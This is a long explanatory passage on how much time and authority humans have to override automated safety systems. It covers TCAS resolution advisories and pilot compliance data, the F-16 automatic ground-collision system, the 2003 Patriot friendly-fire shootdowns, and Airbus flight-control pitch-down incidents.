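Overlap matters because the controller may be preparing an instruction without knowing that TCAS has already issued a resolution advisory (RA). Unless the ground system displays RAs, the controller learns of an RA only when the pilot reports it, and even a display can lag by several seconds. A turn is safer for the controller to suggest than a climb or descent because TCAS commands only vertical movements, but a crew already following an RA may be unable to turn at the same time.

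Software can do the controller's share of this work quickly. *Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) describes a program that planned emergency landings through recorded traffic around Washington, D.C., and sent new routes to any aircraft in the way. In more than 900 simulated forced landings, the program found a workable solution to all 575 conflicts. The slowest solution took 5.7 seconds, including planning and an assumed 1-second delay for a two-way data link.

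That assumed second is far less than the 240 seconds the oceanic standard allows. The total also leaves out the time a pilot would need to read and accept the new route. Adding the standard pilot response time would bring the worst case to about 14 seconds. In 93.5% of cases, the program's advice met a 35-second threshold from an industry standard for avoiding other aircraft, so most of these pilots would have had around 20 seconds to object, and the rest would have had less.

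### From seconds to hours

Other operators have far longer horizons, and with a longer horizon the thing that uses up the time is different.

| Decision | Warning horizon | What uses up the time |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a TCAS command | 15–35 seconds | The aircraft's own movement |
| Resolve a short-term conflict alert | Up to 2 minutes | Passing the instruction from controller to crew |
| Resolve a conflict predicted in cruise | About 20 minutes | Deciding whether the conflict is real |
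| Change a traffic-flow plan | Roughly 2–6 hours | Getting facilities and airlines to agree |
| Reassign a crew after disruption | Minutes to hours | Getting a replacement to the aircraft |

The 20-minute figure is how far ahead the FAA's conflict probe predicts conflicts for domestic cruising traffic. European controllers call this kind of prediction medium-term conflict detection. The traffic-flow figure is based on the planning conferences that the FAA's command center holds with airlines about every two hours. Software such as SMART supports decisions over a similar period.

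A longer horizon gives a person more time to decide, but the prediction is less accurate. An airliner at 480 knots covers 160 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so a 1% error in its expected speed puts it 1.6 miles from its predicted position. That is about a third of the 5 miles that controllers usually keep between aircraft in cruise. Over 35 seconds, the same error amounts to less than 300 feet. A controller looking at a conflict 20 minutes away may do best to wait and see whether it disappears, but nobody has that option after a resolution advisory (RA).

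In crew recovery, schedulers can run out of time even when departures are hours away. If a flight leaves in three hours and a reserve pilot needs two hours to reach the airport, the scheduler has one hour to decide. If a storm has disrupted forty assignments with similar deadlines, the scheduler has an average of 90 seconds for each.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

A fighter pilot diving toward the ground can run out of time to decide while distracted, disoriented or unconscious. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014, after decades of work with NASA and Lockheed Martin. The developers gave it three design rules, in strict order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions.

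There are two reasons to put avoiding collisions last among the priorities of a collision-avoidance system. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. A system that caused a crash by itself would also be worse than having no system.

The computer continuously calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. While the recovery path clears the ground by more than a set margin, the pilot still has time to act and the system does not intervene. When the path is about to come within that margin, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

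The computer acts at the last moment, when a pilot would no longer have time to decide. Symbols on the pilot's display move together as that moment approaches, so an alert pilot can see the automatic recovery coming and pull up first. The pilot can also stop the recovery with a switch on the control stick, for example if the position or the map is wrong.

In May 2016, a student pilot training in Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The aircraft dropped from about 17,000 feet into a steep supersonic dive while the instructor, in another F-16, repeatedly radioed the student to recover. The instructor had judged the danger correctly and given the right command, but the student could not carry it out. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive after it had fallen below 9,000 feet, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery.

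By 2019, the developers credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. Some might have recovered unaided at the last second, so the exact number depends on how investigators interpret the recordings, though there is much less doubt in cases where the pilot was unconscious.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar and software to classify targets. It can fire with the crew's approval, or automatically unless the crew stop it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

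On March 23, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's account of its inquiry, published in 2004, the software classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the battery's crew fired, believing they were acting in self-defence. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because its identification equipment had failed without alerting the airmen. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic around them.

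The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting might have killed them, though, if the target had really been a missile. A minute is much longer than a TCAS command allows, but the crew could do little with it because they had no second source to check against and their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms.

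On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending to prepare for an attack. Because the system was in automatic mode, where the operator had only a veto, it fired once the launchers were ready. The same order would have been harmless if the system had needed the operator's consent to fire.

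In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target. At that ratio, even a very low rate of false classifications could produce as many mistakes as successes. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and improving identification and communications.

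### Whether a few seconds of veto amounts to authority

The F-16 and the Patriot both let a person stop the automated system. Those who consider this real authority can point out that people can do some of their judging before the alarm. An F-16 pilot who is deliberately flying low already knows where the ground is and needs only a fraction of a second to stop an unwanted pull-up. The pilot has also already chosen to fly with the system switched on. On this view, a short time to veto is enough, and longer deliberation would add nothing.

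Critics can reply that a veto is only as good as the judgement behind it. If the machine allows less time than the operator needs to notice and judge an action, the operator cannot tell a correct action from a wrong one, and can only let everything through or stop actions at random. Calling this authority mainly determines who takes the blame. Inagaki and Sheridan's operator is in this position, with full authority but too little time.

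The critics seem right about the Patriot and their opponents about the F-16, because of the evidence each operator had rather than the time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, but they had mostly the computer's own classification to go on. The F-16 pilot may have only one or two seconds, but can look out of the window and so has evidence that the computer lacks. An unconscious pilot cannot use the veto, and exercised whatever authority they had before takeoff.

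US military policy does not set a minimum time for a human decision. Since 2012, a Pentagon directive has required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce, but the Patriot crew that shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003 had enough time to meet almost any such requirement.

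When there is no time to spare, the outcome depends on what the machine does if nobody intervenes. A needless pull-up in an F-16 usually only spoils a manoeuvre, so it makes sense for the aircraft to act unless the pilot overrides it. A needless missile launch kills a friendly crew, while wrongly withholding one may kill the battery's own crew. In Iraq, there were thousands of friendly aircraft in the air for each enemy missile, so the case for making the battery wait was much stronger than it would have been under the mass attack its designers had prepared for.

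## Collision-avoidance commands: why pilots must obey and how often they do not

Obeying a needless TCAS command, like a needless pull-up in an F-16, usually does little harm. The aircraft strays a few hundred feet from its assigned altitude, and the crew explain this to the controller. But the F-16's computer flies the recovery, while on many airliners a pilot has to carry out the TCAS command and so can decline it. The decision also affects the crew of the other aircraft, whose command may depend on the first crew obeying.

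### How TCAS pairs its commands

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with an identity and an altitude. From the replies it calculates how fast each aircraft is closing and how soon it will be at its nearest point. When that time falls below a threshold that depends on altitude, TCAS compares an upward manoeuvre with a downward one and picks a direction that should leave a safe gap. It then selects the gentlest sufficient command in that direction, such as "level off" instead of "descend".

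If both aircraft carry TCAS, the unit that selects a direction first sends the other a message ruling out that direction. If both select the same direction simultaneously, the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a unique identifying number, reverses its selection. Neither crew takes part in this exchange, which ends before they hear a command.

Suppose TCAS commands one aircraft to climb and the other to descend, each at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Once both are moving at that rate, the vertical gap between them grows by 50 feet every second. If the crew told to descend stay level instead, it grows by only 25 feet per second. If they climb at the same rate as the other aircraft, the gap does not grow at all, even though the other crew are following their command.

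A pilot's plan to climb may be sound before the commands are issued but is dangerous afterwards, because the other crew are now climbing too. The pilot normally cannot tell whether the other crew have received a command. In 84% of encounters in the European radar data that Michalski and Drozdowski analysed, only one aircraft received a command, either because the other had no TCAS or because the geometry did not require it to manoeuvre.

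### Japan, January 2001

On January 31, 2001, Japan Airlines Flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing out of Tokyo towards 39,000 feet. Flight 958, a DC-10 of the same airline, was approaching from the west at 37,000 feet. A supervised trainee controller was handling both when the conflict alert sounded, about a minute before the aircraft would meet.

The trainee meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but called Flight 907, the 747, by mistake. The 747's crew read the instruction back and began to descend, and neither the trainee nor the supervisor noticed the wrong flight number. A few seconds later, TCAS commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew obeyed, but the 747's captain continued to descend, so both aircraft were heading down towards the same point.

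The supervisor stepped in and ordered "957", a flight that did not exist, to descend, then told the 747 to climb but got no reply. In the last seconds, the 747's captain saw the DC-10 filling the windscreen and pushed the nose down hard. The aircraft passed about 135 metres apart. The dive threw people and trolleys against the cabin ceiling and injured about 100 people, but all 677 people on the two aircraft survived.

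The captain had two reasons for the decision. The 747 was already descending with its engines throttled back, and the captain feared that pulling up without power at that height could stall it. The captain also had the DC-10 in sight and judged that the 747 could pass below it, but did not account for the DC-10 also having been commanded to descend.

Japan's accident investigators published their report on July 12, 2002, and asked ICAO to make clear that pilots should follow TCAS when its commands conflict with a controller's. On July 1, two aircraft had collided over southern Germany after the same sequence of events that the report described.

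### Überlingen, July 2002

Late on July 1, 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 of Bashkirian Airlines was carrying 69 people, most of them schoolchildren, from Moscow to Barcelona. A DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near the town of Überlingen in airspace controlled from Zurich.

One controller in Zurich was working two consoles while a colleague rested. Technicians had taken part of the radar system down for maintenance, which disabled the visual conflict alert, and the main telephone lines were also out. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their screens and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

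| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller notices the conflict and tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's crew comply |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev, more urgently |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
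| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent to the controller, who does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's crew had heard the command to climb. When the copilot pointed it out, another crew member replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller also told them the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left, so some of the crew were looking for it on the wrong side.

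This was an override by the definition used here, but it is hard to call it disobedience. The German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual treated TCAS as an additional aid and gave more weight to the controller's instructions. The crew received two conflicting orders seven seconds apart and followed the one from the controller, who normally had authority over their altitude. The controller could not see that TCAS had given the opposite order.

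### The rule that followed

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Safety Letter* (November 2002) told crews to follow the RA and notify the controller as soon as possible. ICAO changed its procedures the following year. In Europe, SERA.11014, one of the common rules of the air, now requires pilots to respond to an RA immediately unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. They must follow the RA even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

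A crew who think a descent would take them into a hillside may therefore stay level, but the safety exception does not generally let them choose their own manoeuvre. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over an RA. Being near the aircraft's maximum altitude does not by itself excuse a crew from following a climb command, since they can trade speed for height until a stall warning sounds. This addresses part of the Japanese captain's concern.

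EUROCONTROL gives an example of a defensible refusal. The crew of a CRJ200 regional jet abandoned a landing because an A320 was taking off in front of them, and the A320 then climbed towards their level. TCAS commanded the CRJ200 to descend from 1,800 feet, close to terrain. Its pilot, who had the A320 in sight, turned away instead and passed half a nautical mile behind it.

Once a pilot reports an RA, controllers must not interfere with the manoeuvre until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The pilot then returns to the last clearance and tells the controller.

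This works only if the pilot reports the RA. On June 10, 2011, nine years after Überlingen, a Germanwings A319 was descending over Switzerland towards a Hahn Air Raytheon 390 business jet because of an error by controllers. TCAS commanded the business jet to climb, and its crew began to do so. Nine seconds later, a controller who did not know about the RA told them to descend. They obeyed the controller and descended faster than the A319, whose crew were following a TCAS command to descend. The jet's crew read back two instructions that contradicted the RA without mentioning it.

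The controller then worked out what must be happening and told the crew to follow TCAS. Six seconds later the aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary on an aviation safety site, investigators could not explain the crew's choice. Both pilots were managers at the airline, whose procedures required them to follow the RA.

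Engineers also changed TCAS to cope better when a crew disobeys. The version in use in 2002 could reverse its first pair of commands if they were failing, but not if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, as they may when both descend together. Version 7.1, which Europe now requires, detects that one aircraft is not responding and reverses the command to the other. It does this only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first RA and at least 4 remain before the aircraft are closest.

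Those two conditions leave an 11-second window for a reversal when pilots have 25 seconds of warning, but only about one second when they have the 15 seconds that TCAS gives at low altitude. A reversal also puts the burden on the crew that obeyed. In November 2011, a Finnair crew with another Boeing 757 in sight ignored a command to climb and continued their descent. The Thomas Cook crew in the other aircraft had complied with their first RA, to descend, and then received a second one to climb.

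### What radar recordings show

Resolution advisories (RAs) are rare for any one pilot. A large European short-haul airline told EUROCONTROL that its aircraft received one RA per 6,500 flight hours, so a pilot flying 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years. Michalski and Drozdowski collected the 1,176 RAs in their study from radar messages in which aircraft report their own RAs. The messages were recorded over 12 months and more than nine million flight hours in the busy core of European airspace.

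The study scored pilots' responses to resolution advisories (RAs) in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 or 12 seconds after the RA appears with the speed the RA requires. Method B accounts for the aircraft's motion when the RA began and for the standard pilot response. It counts a crew as following the RA if they have changed their vertical speed as much as expected under those conditions, even if they have not yet reached the required speed.

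| Response | A, 8 seconds | A, 12 seconds | B, 8 seconds | B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | Not separated | Not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| RAs scored | 1,032 | 875 | 894 | 803 |

The largest disagreement is over how many crews flew opposite to the command, and a typical level-off command shows why. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS commands it to level off. The pilot reacts after 5 seconds and pushes the nose down at 0.25 g, which reduces the climb rate by about 483 feet per minute every second. Eight seconds after the command, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Method A records an opposite response because the aircraft should be level, while Method B records a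 correct one because the pilot did everything right.

This matters a great deal because level-off commands made up 65% of the sample. It also calls for caution about the most alarming figure from the study's first edition, that 34% of crews had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international controllers' and pilots' associations, repeated that figure, but under Method B the share is about 1%. Michalski and Drozdowski themselves thought that Method A might be overcounting, though they wanted recordings from the aircraft to confirm it.

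Even with Method B's allowances, 45% of responses were wrong in some way at 8 seconds, most of them too weak. Method B's totals leave out some of the shorter level-off commands, but in the study's breakdown by type of flight, which covers 1,029 RAs, pilots also followed 55%. Airline crews had the highest rate, at 59%, and business jet crews the lowest, at 40%.

Crews followed commands to climb or descend much less often than commands to level off. Eight seconds after the command, they were following 30% of climb commands and 34% of descend commands, compared with 69% and 62% of the two kinds of level-off command. Leveling off means doing slightly early what the crew was about to do anyway, whereas climbing or descending often means leaving an altitude that a controller assigned. Of the 38 aircraft that were flying level when they received a climb or descend command, 24 showed no response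 after 8 seconds.

Estimates from American radar data are broadly similar, with pilots complying with 41% of climb commands and 59% of descend commands. Such figures can change greatly with the rules for scoring a response, as Methods A and B show, so the gap between the American and European figures is weak evidence that the pilots behave differently.

Following the commands seemed to improve the outcome, but the evidence is very limited. Among close encounters with a single climb or descend command, the aircraft passed an average of about 460 feet apart vertically in the seven cases where the crew followed it, under Method B. In 26 cases where the crew did not respond, the average was about 280 feet. The two crews who went the opposite way passed 129 and 69 feet from the other aircraft.

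Some crews get no commands from TCAS. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, TCAS was switched off or not working on 1.4%, and on another 0.6% it was set to give traffic advisories but no RAs. Michalski and Drozdowski believed that most crews in the second group had selected that mode by mistake. In that mode, other aircraft treat theirs as if it had no TCAS.

### How many of the failures were overrides

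The radar study did not examine why crews failed to comply, so most of the failures it found cannot be counted as overrides. A crew who begin a climb but fly it too gently have accepted the command and carried it out badly. Only the crews who did nothing or went the other way, about 10% of the total at 8 seconds under Method B, may have overridden the command.

The results at 12 seconds help to distinguish crews who were slow to respond from those who chose not to. Of the crews who had not responded to a climb or descend command at 8 seconds, 41 still had an active RA at 12 seconds, and 36 of those had still done nothing. If they had only been slow, most should have started to respond by then. With level-off commands, 11 of the 14 crews who had done nothing at 8 seconds had begun to respond by 12. The pattern for climb and descend commands looks more like a decision not to comply than a delay,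 although some of the 36 crews may have missed or misunderstood the command.

EUROCONTROL and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, ran an anonymous online survey to ask pilots why crews do not always follow resolution advisories (RAs). About 3,800 pilots responded, of whom 1,387 had experienced an RA in the previous five years. Of the 1,321 who continued with the questions, 194 (15%) had been involved in at least one RA that the crew did not follow, or did not follow precisely.

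*TCAS RA Not Followed*, a poster from the two organisations, presents this as 15% of RAs, but it is a share of pilots, many of whom had met several RAs. EUROCONTROL's own estimate for RAs is about 11%, or 229 out of at least 2,048. Both counts are partly guesswork, because the pilots who had met the most RAs could answer only "3 or more".

The survey collected 131 reasons. The commonest were:

- the crew saw the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye (59)
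- the RA ended before they could respond (20)
- they were close to the ground (14)
- they did not trust TCAS (6)
- they were on parallel approaches or using closely spaced runways (6)
- a controller had told them to do something else (5)

In Japan and at Überlingen, a crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the resolution advisory (RA). Conflicting instructions now account for only 4% of the reasons pilots do not follow RAs, while seeing the other aircraft accounts for 45%. EUROCONTROL considered that about 38% of the refusals might be legitimate, including those near the ground and those where the RA was too short to follow. Sightings made up 73% of the rest.

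Reasons that amount to a decision account for 98 of the 131, or three quarters. If that share holds for all the RAs that crews did not follow, pilots deliberately override roughly 8% of RAs. That is close to the 10% of radar cases with no response or an opposite one, though the agreement may be partly coincidence. The survey relied on volunteers to remember events from years before and admit to breaking a rule, and a pilot who responded weakly may sincerely remember complying.

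Earlier estimates of how often pilots fail to follow these commands range from 1% to 35%. The lowest came from IATA, which searched European incident reports for key words and so could find only cases reported in those terms. The highest came from data collected in 2011, in which an inappropriate vertical speed was counted as a failure. Without that category, the 2011 figure falls to 14%, with pilots not reacting in 11% of cases and flying in the opposite direction to the command in 3%.

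The best evidence of how pilots respond is in airlines' own flight recorders. IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, written with EUROCONTROL, describes how to score responses from that data. According to Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's going on up there?* (2020), airlines regularly assess their crews but typically do not share the results. Unlike radar analysts, airlines can also ask the crew what they were thinking during a recorded event.

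### Why seeing the other aircraft is a poor reason

Pilots learn throughout their careers to look out of the window, and on a clear day, climbing away from an aircraft that is plainly going to miss may seem perverse. American guidance partly allows for this by letting a crew decline an RA if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can ensure safe separation. The ICAO and European rules contain no such exception, in any weather or class of airspace.

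To override an RA safely, a pilot must correctly judge which aircraft caused it, how high that aircraft is, and what it will do next. EUROCONTROL describes an Avro RJ100 airliner on approach whose crew told the tower that they had an ultralight in sight. TCAS commanded a climb, but the pilot believed the ultralight was above them and decided to pass underneath. It was 200 feet below, so the pilot descended through its altitude. The two aircraft passed about 130 metres apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

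When the RA sounded, the ultralight was 1.2 nautical miles away. At that distance, a height difference of 200 feet is an angle of about 1.6 degrees, roughly the width of a finger at arm's length. The pilot had to judge whether the ultralight was above or below the horizon, which haze, hills or the slope of the airliner's nose could easily disguise. TCAS, by contrast, received the ultralight's altitude from its transponder.

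Even a correct judgement can become outdated. The crew of a BAe 125 business jet had a small Cessna in sight as they came in to land, and ignored a command to climb because they did not realise that the Cessna was also descending. The aircraft passed at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. EUROCONTROL calculated that following the command would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet. The Cessna's pilot saw the jet only at the last moment, so until then only the jet's crew was trying to avoid a collision. If the other aircraft does have TCAS, its crew may manoeuvre suddenly in a way that a pilot watching it could not predict.

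The best case for a pilot's own judgement is that pilots know their intentions, which TCAS does not take into account. It projects the aircraft's present vertical speed forward, even if the crew plan to stop climbing 1,000 feet below the traffic above them. Many level-off commands therefore occur when both aircraft are following their clearances. EUROCONTROL's analysts report a common belief that pilots delay their response until they reach the altitude the controller gave them.

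Such a pilot will usually be right, but knows only one crew's intentions, and both aircraft have to level off where they should. Levelling off a little early has almost no downside, so it is worth doing even if the chance that the other crew have misheard their clearance is tiny.

On closely spaced parallel approaches, crews who have the neighbouring aircraft in sight and have agreed to keep clear of it sometimes switch TCAS briefly to traffic advisories only, so that it issues no avoidance commands. This also removes its protection against other aircraft, but the crew identify the neighbouring aircraft and make the decision calmly, before any alarm sounds.

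Pilots may disregard some RAs near airports because they can see the other aircraft, but the radar data suggest that many failures have nothing to do with what pilots can see. In the survey, 46% of the RAs that crews did not follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they followed, which fits with pilots relying on their eyes near airports. But the radar data showed poor responses at every altitude. Above 29,000 feet, where closing speeds are higher and crews are less likely to see the other aircraft in time, 72% of the climb commands drew too weak a response under Method A, although that method is strict.

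Some pilots disobey a TCAS command because they misunderstand its purpose. In one case, a Boeing 777 was descending towards 4,000 feet when a Cessna Citation climbed towards it from below, and TCAS commanded the 777 to descend through the Citation's altitude. The captain thought descending would bring the aircraft closer together and levelled off instead. They passed half a nautical mile apart horizontally and 100 to 200 feet apart vertically. A command to cross the other aircraft's altitude looks wrong on the display, and only about 30% of pilots in the survey had practised one.

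### Taking the response out of the pilot's hands

One way to reduce bad responses is to issue fewer RAs. Airbus offers a function called TCAS Alert Prevention, which slows an aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its selected altitude if TCAS has issued a traffic advisory. TCAS then no longer predicts that the aircraft will continue through that altitude, so it does not issue a level-off command. The function works through the autopilot or the flight director, the display that shows a pilot how to steer.

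Airbus's autopilot function for resolution advisories (RAs) flies the commanded vertical speed plus 200 feet per minute to help the crew see that the aircraft is responding. A pilot flying by hand gets the same guidance on the flight director. After the conflict, the function guides the aircraft back to its selected altitude. EUROCONTROL's review of possible safeguards found that only this function could limit the harm when a crew fail to follow an RA properly.

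The function should help most with weak and late responses, the largest group in the radar data. It could also reduce deliberate overrides, because a pilot who sees the other aircraft can no longer refuse the command by doing nothing.

The radar study is not a clear test of this. Under Method B, crews of the Airbus A320 family followed 61% of their RAs and crews of later Boeing 737s followed 54%. Michalski and Drozdowski saw no clear difference between the manufacturers, however, and their comparison does not separate aircraft with the automatic function from those without it. Crews of Embraer's regional jets followed a larger share than either group, at 72%.

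ACAS X, a family of systems that includes ACAS Xa, the replacement for TCAS, addresses another reason pilots refuse commands, which is that they believe the commands are unnecessary. Its designers assign a penalty to each alert, reversal and crossing of altitudes, and a much larger one to a collision. A computer then works out in advance which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. Another version, ACAS Xo, is meant for operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches, where the standard logic could produce many nuisance alerts.

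Fewer needless commands should make pilots trust the remaining ones more, but perhaps only slightly. Lack of trust in TCAS made up only 6 of the 131 reasons pilots gave in the survey for not obeying a command. Nearly ten times as many pilots had seen an aircraft outside and relied on what they saw.

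## Whether the controls let a pilot overrule the aircraft

Flight-control computers are harder to override than a TCAS command that the pilot has to fly by hand. On most modern designs, they sit between the pilot's controls and the surfaces that steer the aircraft, and they may weaken or cancel the pilot's input close to a stall or at too high a speed. Whether the pilot can still overrule them depends on the manufacturer's design and on whether the pilot can find and move the right control in time.

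### Hard limits at Airbus, soft limits at Boeing

The pilot of an Airbus A320 flies with a sidestick, a small handle beside the seat. Computers read its position, move the control surfaces, and keep the aircraft within a range of speeds, angles and loads called the flight envelope. Most of these limits are hard, meaning the pilot cannot exceed them with the sidestick. Computers also move the control surfaces on Boeing's 777, but its limits are soft. The control column and wheel become heavier near the edge of the envelope, and a pilot who applies enough force can go beyond it.

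| Danger | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Stall (the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift) | Full back stick holds the aircraft just short of the stall | The column shakes and gets heavier; a pilot who keeps pulling can stall |
| Overspeed | The computers raise the nose and reduce the pilot's power to push it down | The pilot has to keep pushing to stay above the maximum speed, but can do so |
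| Steep bank | Full stick reaches 67 degrees and no more; with the stick released, the aircraft rolls back to 33 | Beyond about 35 degrees the wheel pushes back; the pilot can overpower it |

The 67-degree figure follows from the structural load. In a level turn, the wings must produce lift equal to the aircraft's weight divided by the cosine of the bank angle, which is about 2.6 times the weight at 67 degrees. The A320's computers limit the load to 2.5 g with the flaps up, so a steeper level turn would need more lift than the computers allow.

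Hard limits help most when a pilot has to pull up at once. An Airbus pilot facing a mountain can pull the stick fully back without having to judge when the wing will stall, and the aircraft produces nearly its maximum lift. In January 2009, the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 relied on the same protection when he landed an A320 on the Hudson River without engine power. US investigators found that it let him pull fully back without risking a stall, but also reduced how much the nose rose just before the aircraft hit the water.

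Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that damaging an aircraft is better than crashing it. They often cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that rolled over and dived some 30,000 feet towards the Pacific in 1985 after an engine lost power. The crew pulled out at about 5 g, twice the load Boeing had designed for. The aircraft lost parts of its tail but landed in San Francisco with everyone alive. A hard limit of 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery, but a hard limit on bank angle might also have prevented the roll that began the dive, so the incident supports either design.

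Pilots probably stall or overbank by mistake far more often than they need to do it on purpose. That favours hard limits, as long as the computers have accurate data on what the aircraft is doing. If the computers on an Airbus detect that too many sensors have failed or disagree, they switch to a simpler mode without the hard stall limit. The crew of Air France Flight 447 stalled an A330 in that mode in 2009, after ice had blocked its airspeed probes, and it crashed into the Atlantic. Pilots face a harder case when the data are wrong and the computers do not detect the error.

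### Two Airbus crews and a false stall

On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began to send brief spikes of false data. These units supply the computers with the aircraft's speed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011) traced what happened next to how the computers filtered spikes. When they detected a spike, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a second spike was present just as that period ended, they treated it as real.

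One spike arrived at that moment, and the computers calculated that the A330 was close to a stall. They moved the elevators, the hinged panels on the tail that raise and lower the nose, 10 degrees in the nose-down direction. The captain, who was flying by hand, immediately pulled back on the sidestick. At first this seemed to have no effect, and the aircraft had lost 650 feet by the time it responded. Less than three minutes later, the nose dropped again and the aircraft lost another 400 feet. The two drops injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously.

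The captain could not have done much better. The false command ended within about two seconds, and most of the injuries occurred when people without seat belts hit the ceiling. The investigators knew of no other such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus told crews to switch off the whole faulty unit if the same kind of fault message appeared again, and later changed the filter.

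The crew of Lufthansa Flight 1829 had more time to respond and used it. On November 5, 2014, their A321 was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at similar angles. The computers reject any sensor that disagrees with the other two, so they rejected the only one that still worked. Stall protection activates at a smaller angle of attack as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 accelerated near 31,000 feet, that activation angle fell to the frozen reading, and the computers began to lower the nose.

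The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute and lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off. Even then, the pilot had to hold the sidestick back to keep the nose from dropping again. After exchanging messages with the airline's technicians, the crew switched off air-data units. This removed the false agreement between the frozen sensors, so the computers dropped to the simpler mode and the stall protection ended. The pilots then flew on to Munich.

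A European emergency directive issued that December warned that, in the worst case, even pulling the sidestick fully back would not stop such a descent. It gave crews a procedure for switching off two of the three units. The pilot's strongest override of an Airbus hard limit is therefore a pair of switches on the overhead panel that cut off data to the computers. A crew at 31,000 feet has time to find them, but a crew a thousand feet above a runway probably would not.

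### The JetBlue pitch-down of 2025

On October 30, 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, suddenly pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to the official account reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of US accident records. The crew diverted to Tampa.

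BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, gives preliminary data showing that the aircraft pitched down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pilots played no part in the recovery. The pitch-down probably occurred as control passed between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. Disconnecting the autopilot would not have bypassed those computers, because the sidestick works through them too. The cockpit has a switch for each computer, but few pilots could have worked out which one to press within five seconds.

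A month later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The problem affected one type of ELAC running a recent software version, L104. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* reported from a company document that Airbus had written L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight.

Radiation can flip a single bit in a computer's memory. Designers usually guard against this by having several computers do the same calculation or by storing several copies of important values. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), an engineer who has worked on safety-critical aircraft software for decades, suspected that the L104 software had added a function that no other computer cross-checked. Daniels presented this as a guess, because Airbus had released no further details and the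 US investigation was still open.

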